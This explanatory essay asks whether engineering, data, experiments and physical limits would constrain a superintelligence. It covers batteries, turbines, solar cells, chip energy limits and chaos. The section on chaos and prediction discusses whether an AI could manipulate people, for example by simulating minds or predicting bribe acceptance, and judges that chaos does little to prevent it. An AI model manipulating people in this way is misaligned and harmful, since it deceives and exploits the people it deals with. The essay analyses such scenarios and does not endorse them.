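# Is engineering the bottleneck for a superintelligence? How far technological design can be pushed beyond human ability

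## What is being asked, and the main answers

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far outdo any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work, while still obeying the laws of physics. Writers disagree about what it could make. Some expect it to design medicines, materials and machines far beyond what human engineers could, within years or even days. Others expect it to face the same obstacles that slow human engineers: physical limits, systems too chaotic to predict, data that nobody has collected, and experiments that take months however clever the experimenter is.

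The question is about engineering capability, the ability to find a design that works and get it built. This is different from understanding. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but cannot move the moon, and farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Evidence about how well an AI could understand or predict the world therefore answers only part of the question.

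### Three questions

Asking whether a superintelligence could out-engineer humans runs three questions together:

- Existence: does physics allow designs far better than ours?
- Discovery: can thought find those designs with few experiments?
- Realisation: can anyone build them and spread them quickly?

The question of existence is about headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Headroom varies widely from task to task. In *Superintelligent* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, grades machine performance on a scale from subhuman to optimal. He counts a system as superintelligent if it is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. He includes "optimal" because a careful child already plays games like tic-tac-toe perfectly. Humans have reached the ceiling in such games, the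 level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed. A ceiling can also be low because the task is impossible. For example, no amount of intelligence will predict fair coin tosses correctly much more than half the time.

The answer can depend on which question is asked, as batteries for electric cars show. If the question is whether a better battery could exist, the answer is yes. The energy released when two materials react limits how much a battery made from them can store, and for some pairs, such as lithium and oxygen, that limit is far above what today's lithium-ion cells store.

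For discovery, the answer is mostly no for now. Battery researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, get some help from computer simulations of how atoms and molecules move, but the simulations give only fairly limited predictions. "We are simply unable to design a battery from scratch," one of them says, so they charge and discharge test cells repeatedly. The difficulty comes partly from weak models, which a superintelligence might well improve, and partly from the months of cycling it takes to learn how fast a cell wears out.

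Realisation looks even worse. The battery engineer Greg Offer uses a crude rule that each tenfold increase in the production of a new material takes about three years. Going from the 10 grams a laboratory makes for a paper to a tonne takes five such increases, or 15 years, and going from a tonne to 100,000 tonnes a year takes another 15. Offer reckons the material would then have 2% of the market or less. In an older interview with MIT Technology Review, a battery researcher estimated six to ten years, but for a material that already worked perfectly in the laboratory. A cell maker would test it for two years and might then try it in a small niche product, to avoid taking risks in a large market.

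These figures describe firms that had to raise money, train staff and win over cautious customers, so they could differ under other conditions. A prediction that customers had good reason to trust might make them less cautious, but a firm would still have to build the factory.

Other products face much less of this. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, whereas almost every stage of software development happens inside a computer, so an AI can design and test software thousands of times without touching the physical world. Once the designer is good enough, discovery and much of realisation take little further effort for software, but not for a battery.

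### Two readings of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage sets the pace of a process, however plentiful the other inputs are. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay on what advanced AI might achieve if all goes well, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Calling engineering the bottleneck for a superintelligence can mean two nearly opposite things.

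The question can mean that a superintelligence would lack engineering. It would have plenty of ideas but would have to wait, as human inventors do, for prototypes, test results and factories. The question can also mean that humans lack engineering ability and a superintelligence would supply it. On this reading, physics leaves plenty of room for better technology, the laboratories and much of the data already exist, and the missing input is somebody clever enough to see what to do with them. Amodei's example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial immune component behind it, but took some 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general editing tool.

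The two readings lead to different forecasts of what happens when intelligence becomes abundant. Progress would jump if the shortage is of good designers, but it would speed up only a little, with longer queues, if the shortage is of test results and factories. In a battery laboratory, the test benches could show which shortage applies. Benches standing idle for lack of promising materials would suggest a shortage of design. If promising materials wait months for a free bench, better designers would help less, though still somewhat, because they would send fewer materials that fail.

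Both readings can also be true of the same project at different times. Once a project relieves one shortage, another limits its pace, so it is risky to infer from one great success in design that everything downstream will speed up to match.

### Good's explosion and Kelly's "thinkism"

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician Irving John Good, is a classic statement of the view that intelligence is the scarce input. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be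 the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good had already said in 1959 that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

As an argument about engineering, this has two gaps. First, if the improvement is in the hardware, somebody has to manufacture it, so the explosion can go no faster than manufacturing allows. Second, the argument does not establish how large each improvement will be. Every generation could improve on the one before it and the series could still level off, if the gains shrink fast enough.

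In September 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the idea by stressing the need for experiments, in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He was criticizing a scenario then circulating among people who believed in a sudden technological leap. In this scenario, an AI smarter than any human takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves the folding problem for artificial proteins in a few hours more. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make short proteins, and two days later a courier delivers molecules that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

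Kelly thought machines smarter than humans were possible, and that one might well appear by 2045 or long before. But he objected that the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. He argued that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it does not contain enough of the right data, and the experiments that would supply the data take calendar time. Faster simulations would not remove the delay, because somebody must check them against real cells, at the speed of the cells themselves. He still expected AI to speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly.

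This objection is about discovery, and it is a good one if the timetable is days but weaker if it is years. One step of the scenario has since partly come true. AlphaFold, a program whose makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the folded shapes of a great many proteins. Both sides can cite this as evidence, because the program does in minutes what used to take a laboratory months or longer, but it learned to do so from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

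Kelly sometimes claims more than his argument needs. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider, but they might get more out of old measurements or find a cheaper way to build the collider. In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he says that intelligence also needs imagination, perseverance and intuition. A system better than humans at nearly all cognitive work would have those too. The rest of his objection, that intelligence also needs data and time, is strong.

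### Amodei's five limiting factors

In his essay, Amodei looks for a middle ground between these positions. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more one achieves at a given task when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would be at least close to a superintelligence.

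He then lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, and calls the list a guess. They fit fairly easily under existence, discovery and realisation, though he does not group them that way.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples | Bears mainly on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals live at a fixed pace; software and people respond at theirs | Discovery, realisation |
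| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Discovery |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies moving under one another's gravity are chaotic | Discovery |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trial law, people's habits, the fears that held back nuclear power | Realisation |
| Physical laws | Nothing outruns light; erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy | Existence |

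The speed of the outside world matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Ten such experiments of six months each take five years, even for someone who interprets every result instantly. If the ten were independent, a laboratory with enough resources could run them all at once and finish in six months. The important questions for any field are therefore how long its longest chain of dependent experiments is and whether cleverness can shorten it.

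Intrinsic complexity is a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurement grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. Amodei suspects that economies are a little like this. He writes of their "irreducible complexity", meaning that nobody can reduce them to a formula or run them from a central office. The phrase is also used for an unrelated argument against evolution.

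Amodei thinks some of the five limits will weaken over time as intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors." Biologists might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Physicists might build the bigger accelerator. Better science might make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary, and some jurisdictions might reform how they run them. He treats only physical laws as absolute.

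Amodei's essay depends mostly on this claim about routing around limits, which is plausible for batteries. Suppose a superintelligence found a measurement that could be made in a cell's first week and would predict its condition after ten years. Kelly's point would still apply to the measurement, because someone would have to compare its predictions with cells that had really aged. But they would only have to do this once, and every later design could use the short test. Old cells with good records might shorten the initial wait. Amodei gives examples of such shortcuts, but how often they exist is an empirical question that his examples don't settle. He also leads a company that develops AI, and he himself remarks that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise its benefits.

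The five factors also shape Amodei's view of Good's intelligence explosion. He thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that this will affect the world less than one might imagine, because by then the important limits will be factors other than intelligence.

### Where the main writers stand

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see ample room to surpass human ability, since human brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue from chaos theory that some tasks, chiefly prediction, have provable limits. Amodei and the economist Benjamin Jones both expect the answer to vary by task and field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones expects enormous gains where thinking is nearly all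 of the work, as in pure mathematics, and perhaps only modest ones where experiments make up a large share, as in drug development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that even rapid advances in AI methods would change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Engineering could have ample room for improvement even if long-range forecasting has little, and the economy could still change slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, but they deny that the plateaus must be close to the human range. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that better designs will take decades to spread does not depend on such designs being impossible.

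The sharper disagreements are about discovery and realisation. On discovery, people disagree about how many experiments a much better thinker would still need, and how many of those it would have to run one after another. On realisation, they disagree about how far humans would still set the pace of building. Offer's figure of three years per tenfold step comes from an industry in which humans do the planning, financing and persuading. A superintelligence might do all of these faster, or its customers, suppliers and regulators might still take as long as they do now.

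## How far present technology stands from physical limits

Physics sets a calculable limit on performance in some engineering tasks. Comparing that limit with the best existing machines gives a first estimate of how much improvement is possible, and so a partial answer to whether better designs exist. The last column of the table shows how many times better the limit is than today's figure.

| Task | Limit | Present figure | Room left |
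| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning heat into work in a gas-fired power plant | 1 − Tcold/Thot, about 83% for gas at 1,800 kelvin | 64.18% | 1.3 times |
| Taking energy from wind | 16/27, or 59.3% | About 50% | 1.2 times |
| Resisting a pull, for a carbon-fibre laminate | Roughly a tenth of its stiffness, or 14 gigapascals | 2.24 gigapascals | 6 times |
| Turning sunlight into electricity with a silicon cell | 29.4% | 28.1% | 1.05 times |
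| Calculating with 16-bit numbers | kT ln 2 per erased bit, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation | About 200 times for conventional chips, more for other kinds |

### Heat, wind and strength

A heat engine converts some of the heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one into work. The Carnot limit, 1 − Tcold/Thot with temperatures in kelvin, is the largest fraction of that heat any engine can convert. If the hot gas is at 1,800 kelvin, roughly the temperature in large modern turbines, and the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, the limit is 1 − 300/1,800, or about 83%.

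The most efficient gas-fired power plants use the exhaust of a gas turbine to boil water for a steam turbine. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record efficiency as 64.18%, which Siemens Energy reached at Keadby in England in May 2024. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports an earlier Siemens record of 60.75% at Irsching in Bavaria, so the record rose by about 3.4 percentage points in 13 years. This is slow progress, though faster than turbine maker GE's rule of thumb that a 1% gain normally takes ten years of development.

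Engines have less room for improvement than the Carnot formula suggests. An engine could reach the Carnot limit only by running infinitely slowly, which would deliver no power. In a turbine, the gas also takes in much of its heat before it reaches its peak temperature.

A wind turbine cannot take all the energy out of the wind, because the air has to keep moving to get out of the way. The power it produces is ½CpAρv³, where A is the area the blades sweep, ρ the density of the air, v the wind speed and Cp the fraction of the wind's energy captured. If the air has lost a fraction a of its speed by the time it reaches the blades, the standard theory gives Cp = 4a(1 − a)². The maximum, reached when a is one third, is 16/27, or about 0.59, and is called the Betz limit. Modern turbines reach about 0.5, according to *Improving Wind and Solar Power Prediction with Efficient Wrapper-based Feature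 Selection* (2026).

The Betz limit depends on a simplified picture of the airflow. Liew, Heck and Howland (2024), in *Unified Momentum Model for Rotor Aerodynamics Across Operating Regimes*, dropped the assumption that air pressure behind the rotor returns to normal and got a maximum of 0.5984, about 1% above the Betz limit. *Generalised actuator disk theory* (2025) also finds a slightly higher maximum when it includes turbulence that mixes outside air into the wake.

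A 1% correction matters little to a designer who can enlarge the rotor instead, because doubling its diameter quadruples the power at the same power coefficient (Cp). *Definition of the IEA Wind 22-Megawatt Offshore Reference Wind Turbine* (Zahle, Barlas and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard design for researchers to study, which produces 22 megawatts from a rotor 284 metres across. The largest offshore prototypes installed at the time produced 14 to 16 megawatts.

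Rotors that large need strong materials. A flawless solid would break only under a pull strong enough to separate whole layers of atoms at once. The textbook estimate of that strength is √(Eγ/d), where E is the stiffness, γ the energy needed to create each unit area of new surface and d the spacing between atoms. For many solids this comes to about a tenth of E. The carbon-fibre laminate that Zahle and colleagues specify has a stiffness of 140 gigapascals and breaks at 2.24 gigapascals, about a sixth of this estimate. The comparison is rough because a laminate is a mixture of fibre and resin. Real materials fall short mainly because stress concentrates at tiny flaws, where cracks start.

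Blade designers cannot use even the full 2.24. Zahle and colleagues apply a safety factor of 2.2, which they call conservative. It is the product of a general margin of 1.35 and further factors of 1.35 for ageing, 1.1 for temperature and 1.1 for the way the laminate is made. Someone who could predict exactly how a laminate ages could build a lighter blade from the same material, although confirming the prediction might still mean waiting for laminates to age.

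### Little room left: silicon solar cells

The Shockley-Queisser limit applies to single-junction solar cells, which have one light-absorbing semiconductor. Light comes in packets called photons, and the semiconductor absorbs only photons above a certain energy, its band gap. Weaker photons pass through, and stronger ones lose their surplus as heat. The cell must also emit some light of its own, and emits more as its voltage rises. Its efficiency is therefore

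qV × (photons absorbed − photons emitted) ÷ power of the sunlight,

where V is the voltage, q is the charge of an electron and the photons are counted per second. The best possible choice of voltage and band gap gives 33.7%, the figure that the trade magazine pv Europe reports. Silicon's band gap is not quite the best one, and silicon has an extra loss in which electrons pass energy to one another. Research listed in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* gives its limit as 29.4%.

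The manufacturer Longi has made a large silicon solar cell with an efficiency of 28.1%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Cells made of gallium arsenide, a more expensive semiconductor, are slightly more efficient. A perfect silicon cell would produce less than 5% more power than Longi's from the same sunlight, so even an unlimited intelligence could barely raise the efficiency of silicon cells. It could still make them cheaper or longer-lasting, since the physical limit applies only to efficiency.

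It could also add a second semiconductor on top of the silicon, making a tandem cell that wastes less of the energy in higher-energy photons. pv Europe puts the efficiency limit for tandems of silicon and perovskite, a family of crystals, at up to 43%. Longi's tandem reached 33.9% in November 2023, above the limit for any single-junction cell, and has since reached 35.5%.

Efficient perovskite solar cells are hard to make large. The best perovskite cell in the tables that pv magazine reports has an efficiency of 28.0%, nearly equal to silicon's, but an area of only 0.05 square centimetres. A perovskite module of 0.72 square metres has an efficiency of 19.3%. A better designer could gain far more from perovskites than from silicon alone, though much of the work would be in manufacturing.

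### Orders of magnitude left: computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compared this limit with Nvidia's H100, then one of the leading chips for AI, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule. Each operation therefore uses about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

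Most of that factor is out of reach for a conventional chip, because an operation involves far more than erasing one bit. Thermal noise would randomly flip a transistor that stored only kT ln 2 of energy, so reliable storage needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Each operation on 4-bit numbers switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The chip must also charge the wires between them, and the energy this takes per unit length has hardly changed since 2007, except through lower voltages.

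Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and sampled from it many times. After conversion to 16-bit numbers, their central estimate of the limit was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace chips would reach the estimated limit around 2044. Chips newer than the H100 have presumably closed some of the gap.

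The gap depends heavily on what counts as an erased bit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) considers a pessimistic case in which every transistor in a processor discards a bit at each step. By that count, processors of the time were within a factor of about a thousand of Landauer's limit.

Reversible computing would remove much of the limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't need to erase anything, and Landauer's minimum does not apply. It can also recover much of the electrical energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, describes three drawbacks: extra wiring, extra steps, and a loss of speed roughly in proportion to the energy saved.

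Small devices suggest how far energy losses could fall. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder, built by 2019, that loses 24 kT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's minimum at the adder's own temperature. That temperature is close to absolute zero, so the energy used for refrigeration would have to be added. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate.

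A better chip designer would thus have many separate things to try: lower voltages, shorter wires, fewer transistors per operation, or a different kind of circuit. But closing a large gap is not always worth much. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000, so free electricity would cut the total by only 9%. The same improvement would be worth much more where the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run.

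### Why these limits are weak guides

Each of these limits applies to one way of doing a task, and engineers often get past a limit by doing the task differently. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) quotes Hartmut Spliethoff, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, who says that engineers still regard about 65% as the upper limit for thermal power plants. Reverion, a spin-off from the same university, claims 74.2% for a plant the size of a shipping container. The plant uses fuel cells, which turn chemical energy directly into electricity without a heat engine, so the Carnot formula does not limit that step. The figure is the company's own, and the plant is tiny beside Keadby's 850 megawatts, but it shows that engineers have more room to improve how they generate electricity from gas than to improve turbines, which are already near their limit.

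Lists of limits also leave out tasks that nobody has thought of. An engineer in 1850 could have calculated the maximum efficiency of a steam engine without any hint that radio was possible. If a superintelligence changed the world mainly through new kinds of device, the gaps in the table would be a poor measure of how much it could do.

A physical limit also doesn't show how hard it is to find a design that comes close to it. Pearl Street Station, which opened in New York in 1882, turned about 2.5% of the energy in its coal into electricity. Physicists already understood the Carnot limit, but engineers could not use it to work out which alloys would survive hotter gas or how to cool a turbine blade. They took more than 140 years to raise efficiency from 2.5% to 64%. A superintelligence might have needed five years or fifty, and the Carnot limit can't be used to determine which.

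A general theory of what engineering can achieve would be more useful. In 2023 a user of the discussion forum LessWrong who writes as dr_s asked whether any theory gives tighter bounds than thermodynamics. The replies offered only partial candidates. One was stochastic thermodynamics, which studies systems so small that the random motion of heat matters. It can be used to calculate how much extra energy a process needs to be fast or precise. For example, erasing a bit quickly takes more energy than kT ln 2, and the excess grows as the time allowed shrinks. Stochastic thermodynamics therefore gives a tighter bound than Landauer's principle for a memory device, but someone must first specify the process, and the theory can't be used to determine whether a better battery material exists.

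Even for heat engines, it is hard to find a tighter bound that always holds. A formula for an idealised engine running at maximum power, 1 − √(Tcold/Thot), gives an efficiency of 59% for the temperatures used above. The plant at Keadby exceeds this, which is possible because the formula describes only one way of running one kind of engine, and engineers can choose others.

### What evolution has and has not reached

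Living things show what is possible without relying on any theory of limits. A bacterium is a machine made of molecules, and in good conditions it can build a complete copy of itself in about 20 minutes. Proposals for nanotechnology often start from this proof that self-copying molecular machines are possible, but some of them depend on more than it proves. Cells work in water, within a narrow range of temperatures, and mostly with soft materials. Their existence does not show that a machine built from something like diamond could copy itself, or that anyone could work out how to design one.

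Others argue from biology that little room is left. Evolution has had billions of years and an enormous number of trials, so it may already have come close to the best that molecules can do. It has done so for some tasks. Certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, process molecules almost as fast as the molecules can drift into them, so no redesign could make these enzymes much faster under the same conditions.

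The claim is much weaker for the brain. The essayist Reginald Raye writes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that human brains converge on physical limits, but he cites no measurements. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a figure of about 3 watts for the brain's computing and communication, only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum for the work it does. That minimum is the product of a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 128 erased bits per operation, and kT ln 2 at body temperature.

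The result depends almost entirely on the first two figures. The first comes from the paper's own model of the brain, and the second assumes that the brain calculates with the long numbers that scientific computers use. Ho and colleagues note that existing estimates put the brain's precision closer to 4 bits. With 4 bits instead of 128, the same calculation puts the brain about 40 times above the minimum, and a lower count of operations would widen the gap further. Even a brain that wasted no energy could be a poor engineer, just as an efficient processor can run a bad program. Raye himself expects that a superintelligence could produce vast amounts of new knowledge merely by making better use of existing computers.

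The usual reply to the argument from evolution is that people have already built things that outperform anything evolution made. No animal flies as fast as an airliner or carries as much. The H100 chip's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, while a nerve cell fires at most about a thousand times a second. Evolution is limited because it changes existing organisms in small steps, every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, and it selects only for leaving descendants. It could not produce a jet engine this way, because a jet engine is useless until most of its parts are in place. Engineers built one in a few generations and with far fewer trials because they could reason about a design before building it.

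This reply works for tasks that evolution never selected for or could not reach by small steps, but less well for what cells do best. Some cells can build copies of themselves from sugar and a few salts, which no factory can do. Crops typically store only 1 or 2% of the sunlight that falls on them, while a silicon solar cell turns 28.1% into electricity, but crops also grow from seed and repair themselves. A better designer would probably find the most room for improvement in the tasks evolution didn't select for or couldn't reach, and might do well to borrow from cells for the rest.

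## Chaos: what cannot be predicted, and what can still be controlled

Some tasks can only be done so well because nobody can measure the world exactly. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until even a forecaster who knew every relevant law and had unlimited computing power could not predict what the system would do. Chaos is most of what Amodei means by "intrinsic complexity", and it is the clearest case of a limit that no amount of thinking could remove. Whether it limits engineering depends on how much an engineer needs to predict.

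### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error e0. On average the error grows as

e(t) = e0 · exp(λt),

where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance D. Setting e(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the time this takes:

T = (1/λ) · ln(D/e0).

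If D is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics.

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends a forecast very little. Errors double every ln 2/λ, so halving the starting error extends the forecast by one doubling time. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds about ten days. Faster computers don't help once measurement is the main source of error. A superintelligence could probably build better instruments than ours, but each further ten days would require another thousandfold improvement in accuracy.

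### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) calculated this limit for a simplified pinball table in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for AI Impacts, which researches the long-term effects of AI. The table has three round discs of radius R = 2 centimetres, with gaps of at least L = 5 centimetres between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces, and the player wants to keep it among the discs as long as possible.

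Two parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart, lead towards a disc. A path that is off-centre by b strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so the two paths strike at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives, so the paths separate at twice that difference, 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2L·dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, that is at least (2L/R)·db, or five times the original distance.

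An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by ln 1,000/ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows an object as heavy as a pinball to have a starting error smaller than an atom, although Heninger writes that it doesn't. The principle sets a minimum for the error in position multiplied by the error in velocity, and this minimum is smaller for heavier objects. An 80-gram ball moving at about a metre a second could have a starting error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But correcting the mistake only raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22, and 12 may still be close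 to the practical limit because the discs are bumpy on the scale of atoms.

### The argument for ceilings

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that if skill at a task depends on predicting a chaotic system, the limit on performance can be low even for an unlimited intelligence. They begin with the mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain. If the world were predictable in this way, a sufficiently intelligent system could excel at anything. But such predictions would require perfect data. Real instruments have finite precision, computers round off numbers, and heat and quantum effects disturb everything at small scales. Chaos amplifies all of these errors. Heninger and Johnson accept that many other tasks leave ample room for improvement.

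They are especially interested in whether a superintelligence could predict people. If it could simulate a person's brain, it might try thousands of arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), lists reasons to doubt this. It also dismisses as ridiculous a story in which an AI makes one remark that changes someone's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories making weapons.

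The argument is much stronger for pinballs than for people. Mathematicians can derive how errors grow in a simple system from its equations of motion, but researchers who study brains and societies have to look for chaos in noisy records. The table gives the main evidence, most of it from AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023).

| System | Evidence for chaos | Growth of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
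| Ball among round discs | Follows from geometry | At least fivefold per bounce |
| Small networks of neurons | Clear in some experiments, such as one on guinea pig cells | Double in about 5 to 10 milliseconds |
| Whole brain during an epileptic seizure | Clear in electrical recordings | Double in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |
| Whole brain in normal use | Disputed, because some kinds of noise look the same | Unknown |
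| Road traffic | Flow rates can vary chaotically | Not given |
| Financial markets | Some, but AI Impacts is sceptical of it | Unknown |

One of the better experiments tested how the retina responds to a flashing light. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above nine, the response repeats every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic, and people say the light flickers. This repeated doubling is a well-known route into chaos that theorists had already described in simple equations.

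However, chaos in one part of the body need not make the whole unpredictable. *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (Nautilus, 2014) reports that the 40,000 neurons that control a heart keep such precise time that a transplanted heart can beat for a decade or more without outside control. AI Impacts notes that if the brain is not chaotic at some intermediate scale, such as the firing of neurons, the random motion of atoms averages out before it can affect behaviour. Nobody knows whether this happens in most human decisions.

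AI Impacts sometimes goes further than this evidence allows. On its page on safety arguments, it says the Lyapunov time of chaos in neurons is typically less than a second, and infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would match the original for no more than a second. But the Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor, and the prediction horizon also depends on the size of the initial error. If errors double every 0.4 seconds, as in a seizure, and start at one part in a thousand, the copy stays close for ten doublings, or four seconds.

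Four seconds is still far too short for planning someone's life. But the calculation is about the exact pattern of activity in the brain, and a manipulator mostly needs to predict simpler things, such as whether someone will open an email or accept a bribe, which may depend on habits that last for years. Swindlers succeed without simulating anyone's brain, and a superintelligence could presumably do at least as well with the same methods. So although chaos is a good reason to doubt very long and exact plans for controlling a person, it does little to show that people are hard to manipulate.

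### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Scientists have tested weather more thoroughly than any other chaotic system. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, so Charney's group estimated that forecasts could not work beyond about two weeks.

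In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason why weather forecasts have a limit. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster, and these errors spread upwards from gusts to storms. Finer measurements leave errors in even smaller swirls, where they grow faster still. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest swirl that the forecaster can measure adds only about 63% as much forecast time as the halving before. The total gain therefore never exceeds about 2.7 times the first gain (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ...). In Lorenz's picture, even instruments arbitrarily close to perfect would not extend the forecast past a fixed number of days, whereas under the simple formula better instruments could always add another day.

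Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the atmosphere, and fuller models give slightly longer estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim cite one study estimating that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

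Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They started with the best available estimate of the atmosphere at some time in 2020, ran a forecast, and compared it with what happened. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have improved the forecast, applied them, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% every time. In 61 cases, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. These forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, by a common standard, and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

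Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim call the result an existence proof that some starting state leads to a good 30-day forecast, though they do not yet know how to find that state in time. They think the large-scale atmosphere must be at least this predictable.

Another possible explanation is that the changes steered GraphCast towards the right answer without bringing its starting state any closer to the real atmosphere. GraphCast is itself chaotic, so tiny changes to its starting state have large effects later, and someone who knows the right answer can choose changes that lead towards it. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. The error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts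 got worse.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. The forecasts improved about as much as they had when the starting state was adjusted, so a better forecast does not show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvement shrank from 64% to 10%. This makes it more likely that some of the corrections are real, although the method still depends on hindsight.

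GraphCast and similar models are also poorly suited to measuring the limit of predictability, because tiny errors grow too slowly in them. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same fault in four newer models that give a range of possible forecasts. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions.

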